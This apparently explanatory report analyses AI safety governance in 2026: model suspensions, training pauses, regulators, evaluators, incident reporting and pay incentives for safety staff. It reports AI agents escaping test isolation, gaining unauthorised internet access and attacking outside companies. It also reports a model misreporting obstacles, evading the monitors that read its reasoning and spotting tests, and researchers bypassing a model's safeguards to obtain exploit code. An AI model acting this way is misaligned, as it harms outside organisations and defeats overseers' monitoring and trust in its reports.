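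Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says the order itself gave no specific details.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker systems. Several found the same flaws, and all eight it tested could write the same attack code. If this is right, suspending Fable 5 prevented almost nothing, because an attacker could have used another system.

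Anthropic said from the start that other public systems could find the flaws. It was defending its own product, but anyone with access to those systems could check the claim. Officials couldn't know on the first day whether Amazon's method would lead to something worse, so a short suspension might have been defensible. A nineteen-day suspension is harder to defend if the comparison with weaker systems was correct. Anthropic complained that applying the same standard to all developers would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

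Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic blocked the technique even though it considered what the technique had revealed to be routine defensive work. This is the clearest example here of outside pressure leading a company to block more than its own analysis called for. By September, Fable 5.1 was allowed to look for software flaws again.

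Users complained about the new filter. BridgeMind, a group that tests AI systems, said that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 before the suspension to 25.9 after it because the filter sent too many tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8. To cause such a fall, the filter would have had to divert about 70% of the test's tasks even if Opus 4.8 had failed every one, and more if Opus 4.8 fixed some of the bugs, as it presumably can. The test may have counted every diverted task as a failure, or contained many tasks that resemble security work. Nobody has independently verified the scores, and Anthropic has said only that the filter flags harmless requests "more often".

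### Did the pauses last too long?

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped some training of its most advanced systems for two weeks while it improved the isolation of its training systems and expanded monitoring. It also delayed its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, until 28 August. Anthropic, whose agents had also attacked outside companies during tests, paused some of its training and testing that summer.

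If OpenAI had carried on after the attack, it would have been running similar systems before it had fixed the weaknesses. Stopping seems to have set OpenAI back only modestly, since it still began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than eight weeks after the attack.

The agent that reached an outside chatbot in September got past the improved defences, although the new monitoring caught it within minutes. So the first pause helped but did not solve the problem, and if anything it looks too short.

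OpenAI had set traps to see whether a system would attack the surrounding security infrastructure when its assigned task was very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of those tests and Astra in none. But in a simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so its perfect score on OpenAI's tests was not a good reason to relax safety measures.

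The second pause, in late September, was much broader. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had resumed by mid-November, after cutting off the systems' internet access. If that was the main remedy, OpenAI could perhaps have cut the connection in September and carried on with most of its work. But some training tasks may have depended on the internet, and when OpenAI reviewed earlier runs, it found more unauthorised access that it had missed. The pause gave it time to look for such cases before it created new ones.

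### Was it needless to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump, while its chief executive was publicly calling for a slowdown. Looking cautious would have helped the company at that moment, but it may not have chosen the timing, because the *Wall Street Journal* reported the delay before OpenAI confirmed it.

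Most users lost little. OpenAI had planned to release the system in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so users waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improvement on GPT-6 Astra. Developers also pay 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than they did for GPT-6 Astra.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But GPT-6.2 omitted obstacles from its reports more often, was better in some tests at evading the monitors that read its reasoning, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because test results become more misleading as systems improve. On that view, the mistake was to release GPT-6.2 in November. If OpenAI published both systems' results on the same tests, outsiders could check whether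 it accepted in November what it had rejected in September.

### Waste or cheap insurance?

Safety measures can increase the harm they are meant to prevent. Suppose a filter on cybersecurity requests blocks 99 defenders and one attacker. The attacker would have carried out one attack, and each defender would have fixed a flaw that otherwise had a 2% chance of leading to an attack. Blocking all 100 people prevents one attack but allows about two others on average. OpenAI and Anthropic try to avoid this by giving vetted users fuller access, which helps only if enough defenders can get it quickly.

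Withholding a system from the public can also fail to address the main danger. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an OpenAI test, so withholding a public release would not have stopped them.

The case for precaution is that many of these measures do little harm compared with the disasters they might prevent. Suppose a broad filter wrongly blocks 10 million requests before the company refines it, and each block costs the user $1 in lost time or a worse answer, for a total of $10 million. If a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage, the filter only has to lower the chance of one by more than a tenth of a percentage point to be worth having. The companies have also relaxed some of their filters within months, so an overly cautious launch doesn't have to burden users forever.

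Many people inside the companies think doing too little about safety is a bigger mistake than doing too much. Some of the more than two dozen sources Axios spoke to wanted new training to stop. Insiders know more about the unreleased systems than their critics do, but Inc. Russia points out that outsiders cannot check what insiders say.

The figures published so far aren't enough to settle the dispute. Independent biologists and security specialists could read random samples of blocked and allowed requests to estimate how often a filter makes each kind of mistake. They would also need to know what the blocked users did next, because a filter does little good if attackers get the same help elsewhere, as Anthropic says they could have done in June. If the weaker system answers harmless questions almost as well, blocking them by mistake also does little damage.

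To judge whether a pause was justified, outsiders would need a record of what engineers found and fixed during it. A two-week pause that uncovers several open routes to the internet was probably worthwhile. A company that pauses repeatedly and finds nothing is probably pausing too readily, unless its engineers don't know what to look for.

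## Which way do AI regulators and outside evaluators lean?

Regulators can demand a company's records of its pauses and filters, and in some places they can stop its work. Outside evaluators can test a system themselves if the developer lets them. Both have their own incentives, and officials in Brussels have to worry about different people than officials in Washington or Sacramento do.

### Brussels has only asked questions so far

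The European Union has the widest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has enforced the AI Act against developers of general-purpose systems. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a system, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" systems, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

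In late August the office sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety and others about copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could begin in December or January. The Commission replied that it had sent only requests for information and was assessing the answers. By early December it had apparently imposed no fines or restrictions under these powers.

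If the office stopped an American system needlessly, the developer could challenge the decision in the EU's courts and complain to the US government. President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If the office missed a danger, it would have to answer to the European Parliament and the press, particularly if the victims were European. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their agents' attacks affected any organisation based in the EU.

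These pressures favour steps like a request for information, which counter accusations of inaction but give Washington little to retaliate against. But a careful regulator would also start by asking questions, and the office can test a system itself if the answers are inadequate. Four months is too short to tell whether the office is being timid or careful. Its most drastic power, recalling a product, would also have done little against the summer's attacks, because a recall doesn't stop agents in a company's internal tests.

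Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She added that such statements might be marketing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. If the office acted on her advice, a developer that kept quiet about a danger would do better than one that admitted it.

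### Washington disclaimed a power, then used another

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary 30-day testing programme for advanced systems before release. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the government may classify the benchmarks used to decide which systems qualify, so the public might never see them. On 12 June, officials used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that they did not publish the export-control directive.

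Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, so an official who wanted to hold back an American system on general safety grounds would be defying him. The federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is also in a weak position. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a proposal to give it a basis in law, making it harder for a president to close.

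National security concerns give officials more reason to intervene. An official who ignored a warning that foreigners could exploit Fable 5 would have found that hard to justify, and the administration already disfavoured Anthropic, which it had banned from Pentagon contracts in February. The Cato Institute objected that the government had forced the shutdown without any public explanation. Such secrecy makes needless interventions harder to notice. Anthropic had to learn what Amazon's researchers had done before it could show that weaker systems found the same flaws.

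Federal officials seem likely to intervene too rarely in ordinary cases, but perhaps too readily when they can cite national security and the company has little support in the White House. One suspension is weak evidence that they intervene too readily, and nobody has shown that politics influenced it.

### States have voters to please and grants to lose

California, New York and Illinois have laws on advanced AI that mostly make developers publish safety plans, report incidents or accept independent evaluation. A state would generally have to go to court to stop a system.

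The federal government has tried to discourage states from regulating AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband grants. In February the White House told Utah that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring public safety plans, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after an industry group asked him to veto it.

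State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, face different incentives. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid further tests of advanced systems until the company has adequate safeguards, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. An attorney general can take credit for requesting such a halt, and shares the blame with the judge if it proves unnecessary.

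States may also disagree because the losses from a halt fall unevenly. Suppose a halt causes a loss of 1, half to users across the country and half to the developer's owners and staff in California, while a missed danger causes a loss of 19, spread evenly across the population. For the country as a whole, the right threshold for intervening is a 5% risk. A state with 5% of the population that considers only its own residents would want a halt whenever the risk is above 2.6%. California, with 12% of the population, would wait until the risk was above 20%. But California has also sued OpenAI, so where the companies are located evidently isn't the only thing that determines a state's position.

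### Britain's institute can test but not forbid

The UK's AI Security Institute can't order anyone to stop, so it can err only by raising false alarms or missing dangers. Developers voluntarily let it test their systems before release, so a false alarm may make them slower to share the next one. If it misses a danger, people may ask what the institute is for, but it can point out that the company chose to release the system.

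The institute depends on developers for access, which ought to make its reports milder. Still, it published its findings about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, which can't have pleased OpenAI. Taxpayers fund the institute, so a developer that dislikes a report can deny it access but can't cut its funding. Alarming results may even help the institute justify its budget.

### A draft law that makes stopping hard

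Anthropic's draft federal law, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would let officials stop a dangerous system, but only under strict conditions. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a system escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

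Only the commerce secretary could seek an order, according to Wiblin, and the secretary would have to sign off on the case personally and prove to a single federal court in Washington that nothing less restrictive would work. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't mention the harm of letting the system run. That objection is a little unfair, because the government would already have had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

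The word "imminent" probably matters more than the size of the catastrophe. Suppose a system has a 1% chance each month of causing a harm of 20, and halting it loses 0.1 a month. Halting it prevents an expected loss of 0.2 a month, so halting is worthwhile until somebody fixes the system. But officials could hardly tell a judge in any given month that the harm was imminent.

The 45-day limit on each order adds to the difficulty. To keep a system offline for six months, the government would have to win four hearings. If it had an 80% chance at each, it would win all four only 41% of the time. The true figure might be higher, because a judge who had granted the first order would probably be more willing to renew it, but the department's lawyers would still have to prepare the case four times.

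Giving the power to one official should make her more cautious, because everyone would know whom to blame for a disaster. But the high standard of proof also gives her an excuse, because she could say afterwards that no judge would have granted the order, and nobody could prove her wrong.

### Does fear of political misuse justify it?

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement that thezvi reprints. He said the power to halt a system is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse", and that Anthropic wants courts to act quickly in emergencies, as they can over urgent workplace hazards. He conceded that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said the damage thresholds come from California law.

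thezvi replies that under the federal workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The comparison therefore supports stopping a system first and arguing about it afterwards.

Anthropic has good reason to fear that officials could misuse regulatory powers. The Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which led business partners to reconsider their contracts. A judge temporarily blocked the designation (Axios' *AI+ Government*), and by September a court had struck it down (Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing*, 2026). Wiblin, who opposes Anthropic's draft bill, accepts that hostile officials could use wide discretion to extract political concessions while ignoring dangerous research. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI also prefers a stronger bill, but thinks someone who takes safety seriously could want weaker shutdown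 powers if they distrusted the executive branch (quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*).

The draft would not protect Anthropic very well. Cimino says it leaves in place the government's export controls, which it used to take Fable 5 offline in June. An administration that wanted to hurt the company could use those controls again without having to prove an imminent catastrophe, while a well-meaning commerce secretary who used the new procedure would have to meet its full standard of proof.

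Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court. A secretary who refused to act could then no longer block every case, and a hostile secretary would gain no new power. But the draft contains a clause on states' power to halt systems that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, and Wiblin thinks the clause is there to remove that power. He notes that states would keep it under the leaked text, which doesn't connect the clause to the part that overrides state law.

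Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a law that rarely stops anyone. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Critics usually compare its draft with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. That bill would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous systems, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Bullock considers Anthropic's draft weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write new rules, but better on evaluators' access to information. Anthropic's draft would also let a court halt internal use of a system, where the summer's attacks began.

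Anthropic has since moved closer to its critics' position. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block training or deployment when a system's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not improved to match. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to do the testing, and would let states adopt stricter rules. The proposal will help only if the eventual law sets a standard of proof that officials can meet in time.

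### Who chooses the evaluator?

Under Anthropic's October draft, the government would rely heavily on outside evaluators for evidence. Developers could choose and pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, but they could certify their own competence.

Such a rule protects an evaluator's fee this year, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator next year. Bullock predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This could happen even if every evaluator is honest. For example, four evaluators might disagree about how much risk deserves a warning, and set their thresholds at 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. If a system carries a 15% risk, all but the evaluator with the 20% threshold will warn about it. A developer that dislikes warnings can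 hire that evaluator, whose business then grows. Cimino says that Anthropic is still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

Even an evaluator that charges nothing needs access, and the developer usually decides who sees an unreleased system, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. The developer can also decide which employees talk to the evaluator. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its contact for the evaluator METR, and whatever the reason, this may have made other employees more guarded with evaluators.

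There is little direct evidence that any of this changes what evaluators report. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, note that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when developers pay them. They add that in 2025 a group of evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum, proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside. The group presumably considers the problem real, but its proposal doesn't show how often anyone has softened a finding. There seems to be no publicly documented case in AI. Contracts are mostly private, so outsiders generally can't tell who may veto a publication.

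Letting developers veto evaluators' reports could mislead readers even if every published report were accurate. If evaluators wrote ten favourable and ten unfavourable reports, and developers blocked five of the unfavourable ones, a third of the published reports would be unfavourable instead of half.

Evaluators can also benefit from alarming findings, which attract journalists, donors and government contracts. These benefits may partly offset the pressure from developers, but probably least for evaluators that depend on developers' fees.

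### What must companies report, and how quickly?

Regulators can rely less on evaluators if companies have to report dangerous incidents themselves. By November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted such duties for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. New York has since settled the details of its own law. The American and European rules differ a good deal:

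| | What counts | Deadline | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California (SB 53)** | Catastrophic harm, injury or death after theft or loss of control of a system, and some deception by a system | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| **New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027)** | Similar incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
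| **EU (AI Act)** | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Heavy fines could lead developers to report everything, as banks do in the crying-wolf model. Suppose a report costs a developer $2,000 to prepare, and the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering an unreported incident. If the fine is $1 million, the developer will report any event with more than a 2% chance of being a reportable incident. A developer with $40 billion in yearly sales could face a maximum European fine of $1.2 billion, and would report any event with more than a 1 in 60,000 chance of being reportable. That could include nearly everything its monitoring systems flag. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but even if the developer expected a fine of only 1% of that amount, the cut-off would be about 1 in 600.

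Short deadlines can also make reports less informative, because after only three days of investigation a company may not know which events are serious. But the attack on Hugging Face lasted little more than two days, so even a report after 72 hours would have come too late to stop it. An early alert followed by a fuller report would give regulators both speed and detail, but it would create more paperwork.

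Narrow definitions create the opposite problem. thezvi complains that the company would not have to report the Hugging Face attack under thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths, though any reasonable person would want it to. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no incident that the leading companies have disclosed comes near those thresholds. Regulators who receive only reports of catastrophes can't learn from near misses. Anthropic's draft bill partly addresses this by requiring a report whenever a system breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, whatever the damage.

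A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. If the duty begins only when a company discovers an incident, a company with poor monitoring has less to report. OpenAI found some of its agents' unauthorised internet access only when it reviewed old training runs. Fines give banks a reason to check their transfers only because the authorities may uncover crimes themselves, but an AI regulator may be unable to detect incidents without the company's help.

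Wei and Heim warn that regulators, too, may avoid asking for incident reports if they think a long list of incidents will reflect badly on them. American aviation avoids this problem by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run its confidential reporting scheme. Wei and Heim also note that few schemes manage both to punish companies and learn from them, because people report less freely to someone who can fine them. California's first annual summary of its incident reports is not due until 2027, so nobody outside the government can yet tell whether companies are reporting too much or too little.

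### The rush of inquiries

The attacks of summer 2026 led to lawsuits from states, questions from the European Union and a proposed "AI Kill Switch Act" in the United States. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that Senator Ed Markey joked that the country would need "to plant new forests" to print all the subpoenas.

Officials would behave this way if they feared blame for the next missed danger, but also if they were simply responding to new evidence. Regulators can't directly observe what a developer's systems are capable of, as Dave and colleagues point out, so they have to rely on published tests, incident reports and the news. The discovery that agents can escape from tests at two leading companies is a good reason to think the risk is higher than it seemed.

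What officials investigate next could help distinguish between these explanations. If they mainly fear blame, they will concentrate on companies already in the headlines and on attacks like the last one. Officials who are following the evidence will also examine developers that have reported nothing, since some of those may just have worse monitoring. In August the Commission sent requests about copyright to more than 30 companies, but in October it sent its questions about attacks to the two that had already disclosed them.

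Inquiries also shouldn't be counted as interventions. Fable 5's 19-day suspension in June seems to be the only time an American or European authority has taken an AI system offline because it might help attackers, and it was probably unnecessary, at least for most of that period. The attack on Hugging Face happened three weeks before the AI Office gained its powers, so the office didn't miss a chance to intervene. The eight states' lawsuit may be the first real test of whether a judge will halt a developer's internal work before anyone has been hurt.

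## How could safety staff be paid, judged and protected so that they err less?

Regulators influence safety staff mostly through the companies that employ them. The employer sets their pay, chooses who reviews their work and decides whether they keep their jobs, so it could change how staff make decisions without waiting for a new law. The simplest idea is to pay staff for deciding well, which economists have tried with bankers.

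### Paying for good decisions

A bank's loan officer does a job rather like a safety tester's. He reads a file and approves or refuses a loan, and a bad approval usually loses the bank more than a needless refusal. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper gave about 200 Indian loan officers real applications from small businesses. The researchers already knew how each loan had turned out. Every batch of six files contained four loans that borrowers had repaid, one that had gone bad, and one application that the original lender had refused.

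The officers worked under different pay schemes. For each scheme, the table shows the pay in rupees, the default risk above which an officer who cared only about money would refuse a loan, and what the officers did.

| | Modest reward for good loans | Large reward and large penalty | Reward for every loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for approving a loan that is repaid | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Pay for approving a loan that goes bad | 0 | −100 | 20 |
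| Pay for refusing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk above which refusing pays | 50% | 33% | Never |
| Good loans approved | 78% | 75% | 87% |
| Bad loans refused | 28% | 39% | 19% |
| All decisions that were correct | 64% | 64% | 65% |

Pay changed which mistakes the officers made, but a bank that only counted correct decisions would have missed the effect. Officers who earned money on every loan missed more bad ones, while those who faced the large penalty refused 11 more of every 100 bad loans and only 3 more of every 100 good ones. Under the modest scheme, officers were poor at telling good loans from bad, so refusing more loans without judging them any better would have caught only three or four more bad ones per 100. The officers who faced the large penalty also seem to have read the files more carefully. In sessions where each extra section of a file cost 3 rupees, the penalty led them to spend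 about one rupee more per loan.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. With controls for the individual officer and loan, the improvement in spotting bad loans fell to about 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The penalty also didn't make officers better at refusing the applications that the original lender had refused.

Under all of these schemes, an officer earned the same for refusing a good loan as for refusing a bad one, because a real bank never learns whether a refused borrower would have repaid. An AI company has the same difficulty with a system it withholds. It could copy the large penalty for approving bad loans, which should reduce missed interventions, but staff would then have little reason to avoid needless ones.

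Delay can also weaken the effect of penalties. When Cole and colleagues paid the officers three months later instead of straight away, the large penalty no longer made them spend more on information. Harm from an AI system could take years to appear, and by then the person who approved it may have left.

Pay was also not the only influence on the officers. Those who earned money on every loan they approved still refused 16% of applications, even though each refusal lost them money, perhaps because they worried about their reputations or disliked approving loans they thought were bad. Officers at the 75th percentile of diligence opened 45% more sections than those at the 25th, a bigger difference than any pay scheme made. A company might therefore gain more from hiring careful people than from designing better bonuses.

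### Why a clean record proves little

Loans go bad often enough for a bank to learn something from a loan officer's results, but disasters are much rarer. Suppose a careful tester and a careless one each clear four systems a year. Each system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster if the careful tester cleared it and a 5% chance if the careless one did. The careful tester then has a 96% chance of a year without a disaster, and the careless one has an 81% chance.

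A manager might initially think a tester is equally likely to be careful or careless. After a year without a disaster, the manager should put the chance that she is careful at only 54%, and after five such years at 70%. If there is a disaster in the first year, there is still an 18% chance that a manager who blames her is blaming a careful tester. So a bonus for avoiding disasters would mostly reward luck.

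The psychologist Cristina Banks warned at a 2024 workshop on AI risk that rewarding people for being accident-free can lead them not to report accidents (National Academies, *Safety in Context*, 2025). Managers can also shift results from one year to another. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, and they produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying early for services, at the company's expense (Tetlock and Mellers, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, 2011). A safety manager with a similar bonus could delay a test that might reveal problems until the next bonus year.

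### Scoring forecasts instead of disasters

Testers could estimate how likely an event is, and the company could score them on how close they came. Under the Brier rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 20% therefore brings a penalty of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't.

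Suppose a tester believes the chance is 20%. If she reports 20%, her expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. If she reports 0% to please the people running the launch, it rises to 0.20. If she reports 50% to frighten them, it rises to 0.25. In general, her expected penalty is 0.16 plus the square of the gap between what she reports and what she believes, so she minimizes it by reporting what she believes.

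The rule separates estimating how likely harm is from deciding how much risk to accept, so executives can make that decision openly. This separation is the rule's main appeal for Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*. Critics blamed American intelligence agencies for missing the attacks of September 2001 and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that didn't exist. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". An agency that has just missed a danger lowers its threshold for warnings, gives too many false alarms, and then raises the threshold again, without getting any better at telling real dangers from imaginary ones. Tetlock and Mellers hope that scoring forecasts would lead agencies to find out which methods, training and people are most accurate, which could reduce both mistakes at once. They admit that nobody knew how much agencies could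 improve. Weather forecasters, who learn the outcomes of their forecasts every day, are one of the few professions whose stated probabilities match what happens.

The rule encourages honesty less when the event is rare. A tester who believes that the risk is 5% and reports 1% raises her expected penalty only from 0.0475 to 0.0491. If the company stops releases at 5%, her false report could let a dangerous system through, but it adds so little to her penalty that a manager's disapproval would probably matter more to her.

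A company that scores forecasts only for the systems it releases gives its forecasters a reason to exaggerate the risk. Suppose a forecaster believes that the risk is 4%. If she says so, the company releases the system, and her expected penalty is 0.038. If she says 6%, the company withholds it, nobody finds out what would have happened, and she gets no penalty. Tetlock and Mellers list this difficulty among the usual objections to scoring forecasts, because a warning that leads people to prevent the harm will look wrong afterwards. They mention the Y2K computer bug, since people still argue about whether the danger was real.

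It would be better to score testers' predictions on questions that get an answer whether or not the company intervenes, and to choose events that happen fairly often. Examples are whether a second team will reproduce a flaw, whether outsiders will get past the filter within a week, and whether the agent will try to leave its isolated test environment in the next thousand runs. A company can keep testing a system it has withheld, so testers who called for a delay would be scored too. Skill at predicting test results doesn't guarantee skill at predicting harm to the public, but a tester who keeps getting the test results wrong probably isn't much good at predicting harm either.

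Tetlock and Mellers expect some managers to cheat here too, by adding easy questions to raise their teams' scores or by arguing that a wrong forecast was "almost right". They also worry that analysts would keep information from one another, though scoring whole teams reduces that temptation. Somebody outside the team should choose the questions and write down in advance what would count as a yes.

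### Judging the reasoning

A company could instead judge staff by how they reached a decision, regardless of the outcome. Psychologists call this process accountability, in contrast to outcome accountability, which means judging people by results. Process accountability protects a tester who made a sensible decision but was unlucky. It would also let managers assess a decision to delay, because they can examine the reasons for it even though they can't see what would have happened without the delay.

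Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that making people explain themselves can improve their thinking, have no effect or make their biases worse. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. But people do think more critically when they know before deciding that they will have to answer to an audience they respect, don't know what that audience thinks, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

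AI companies would find these conditions hard to meet because staff know whether the chief executive wants to launch. A tester who has to justify her conclusions to him will be tempted to find reasons for the answer he wants. A panel could come closer to meeting the conditions if its members didn't share their opinions until they had read her analysis, and if some of them had no stake in the launch.

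Judging people by their reasoning (process accountability) has no clear advantage over judging them by their results. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments and found no significant difference overall. People did better on simple tasks when they had to answer for their reasoning, and better on complex tasks when they had to answer for their results. One of the included studies, *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, also found that the advantage of process accountability disappears in more complex tasks.

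These results are a weak basis for choosing a policy. They seem to count against judging the reasoning, since deciding whether an AI system is safe is surely a complex task, but all nine experiments took place in laboratories, most of them with students, on tasks such as predicting how popular a phone would be. Participants could be scored against a known answer, which a safety team usually lacks. The results also differed greatly between experiments, even within the simple-task and complex-task groups. The review lists identical group sizes for two unrelated experiments, and its groups add up to 1,362 people, although it reports 1,080.

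The more practical danger is that following the process becomes a formality. Tetlock and Mellers describe how reviewers can end up trading favours, and how analysts can spend their effort on looking rigorous. A safety team could produce a 200-page report that cites every test and still avoid the one question that might stop the launch. Scoring some forecasts would help to expose this, because a team with thorough paperwork and poor forecasts would have to explain the mismatch.

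### Reviewing delays as well as releases

Most reviews start with something that went wrong, so they find missed interventions and overlook needless ones. In a company whose managers resent every delay, staff may instead face more scrutiny for needless interventions than for missed ones. Two-sided accountability means examining both decisions to intervene and decisions not to, whether or not anyone has complained.

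For example, a panel could examine 20 delays and 20 releases chosen at random. To avoid hindsight bias, its members shouldn't know what happened next. They would read only what was known at the time, estimate the risk, and say whether they would have released the system. If the panel would have released 12 of the delayed systems and stopped only one of the released ones, the safety team is probably too cautious. If those numbers are reversed, the team is probably too lax.

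The panel also mustn't treat every needless delay as a mistake, since most delays will prove needless even when the threshold is right. It should instead judge whether the estimate of the risk was reasonable.

AI companies release only a few major systems a year, far too few for random sampling. But a panel could sample the many smaller decisions they make, such as whether to give an agent internet access during a test, pause a training run after an alert, or have a filter block a type of request.

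The effect on individual staff could be large. The invented safety employee had a private threshold of 64%. If reviews traced 60% of missed dangers to her instead of 20%, and managers cut the penalty for a needless delay from 4 to 1, her threshold would fall to 13%. If they dropped that penalty entirely, her threshold would fall to zero and she would stop everything. Promising never to punish delays, as some airlines do for go-arounds, therefore works best when somebody still checks whether the delays made sense.

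There doesn't seem to be any published trial of such reviews in a safety team. One warning comes from surgical training. At the National Academies workshop, the psychologist Tara Behrend described students who were so afraid of an AI training system recording their mistakes that they performed unnaturally and learned less. A company could reduce that risk by using the samples to correct a team's rules and thresholds, and not to appraise individuals.

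### Keeping safety staff away from launch bonuses

A tester is in an awkward position if her manager's bonus depends on the launch she wants to delay. She could instead report to a head of safety who answers to the board, and someone outside the product teams could decide her pay and promotion. This lowers the private formula's penalty for needless interventions. European banking rules similarly require that risk-control staff's pay not depend on the results of the business units they oversee.

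Some evidence comes from the financial crisis. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli rated large American banks on the strength of their risk management, based partly on whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives and how his pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better stock returns during the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive.

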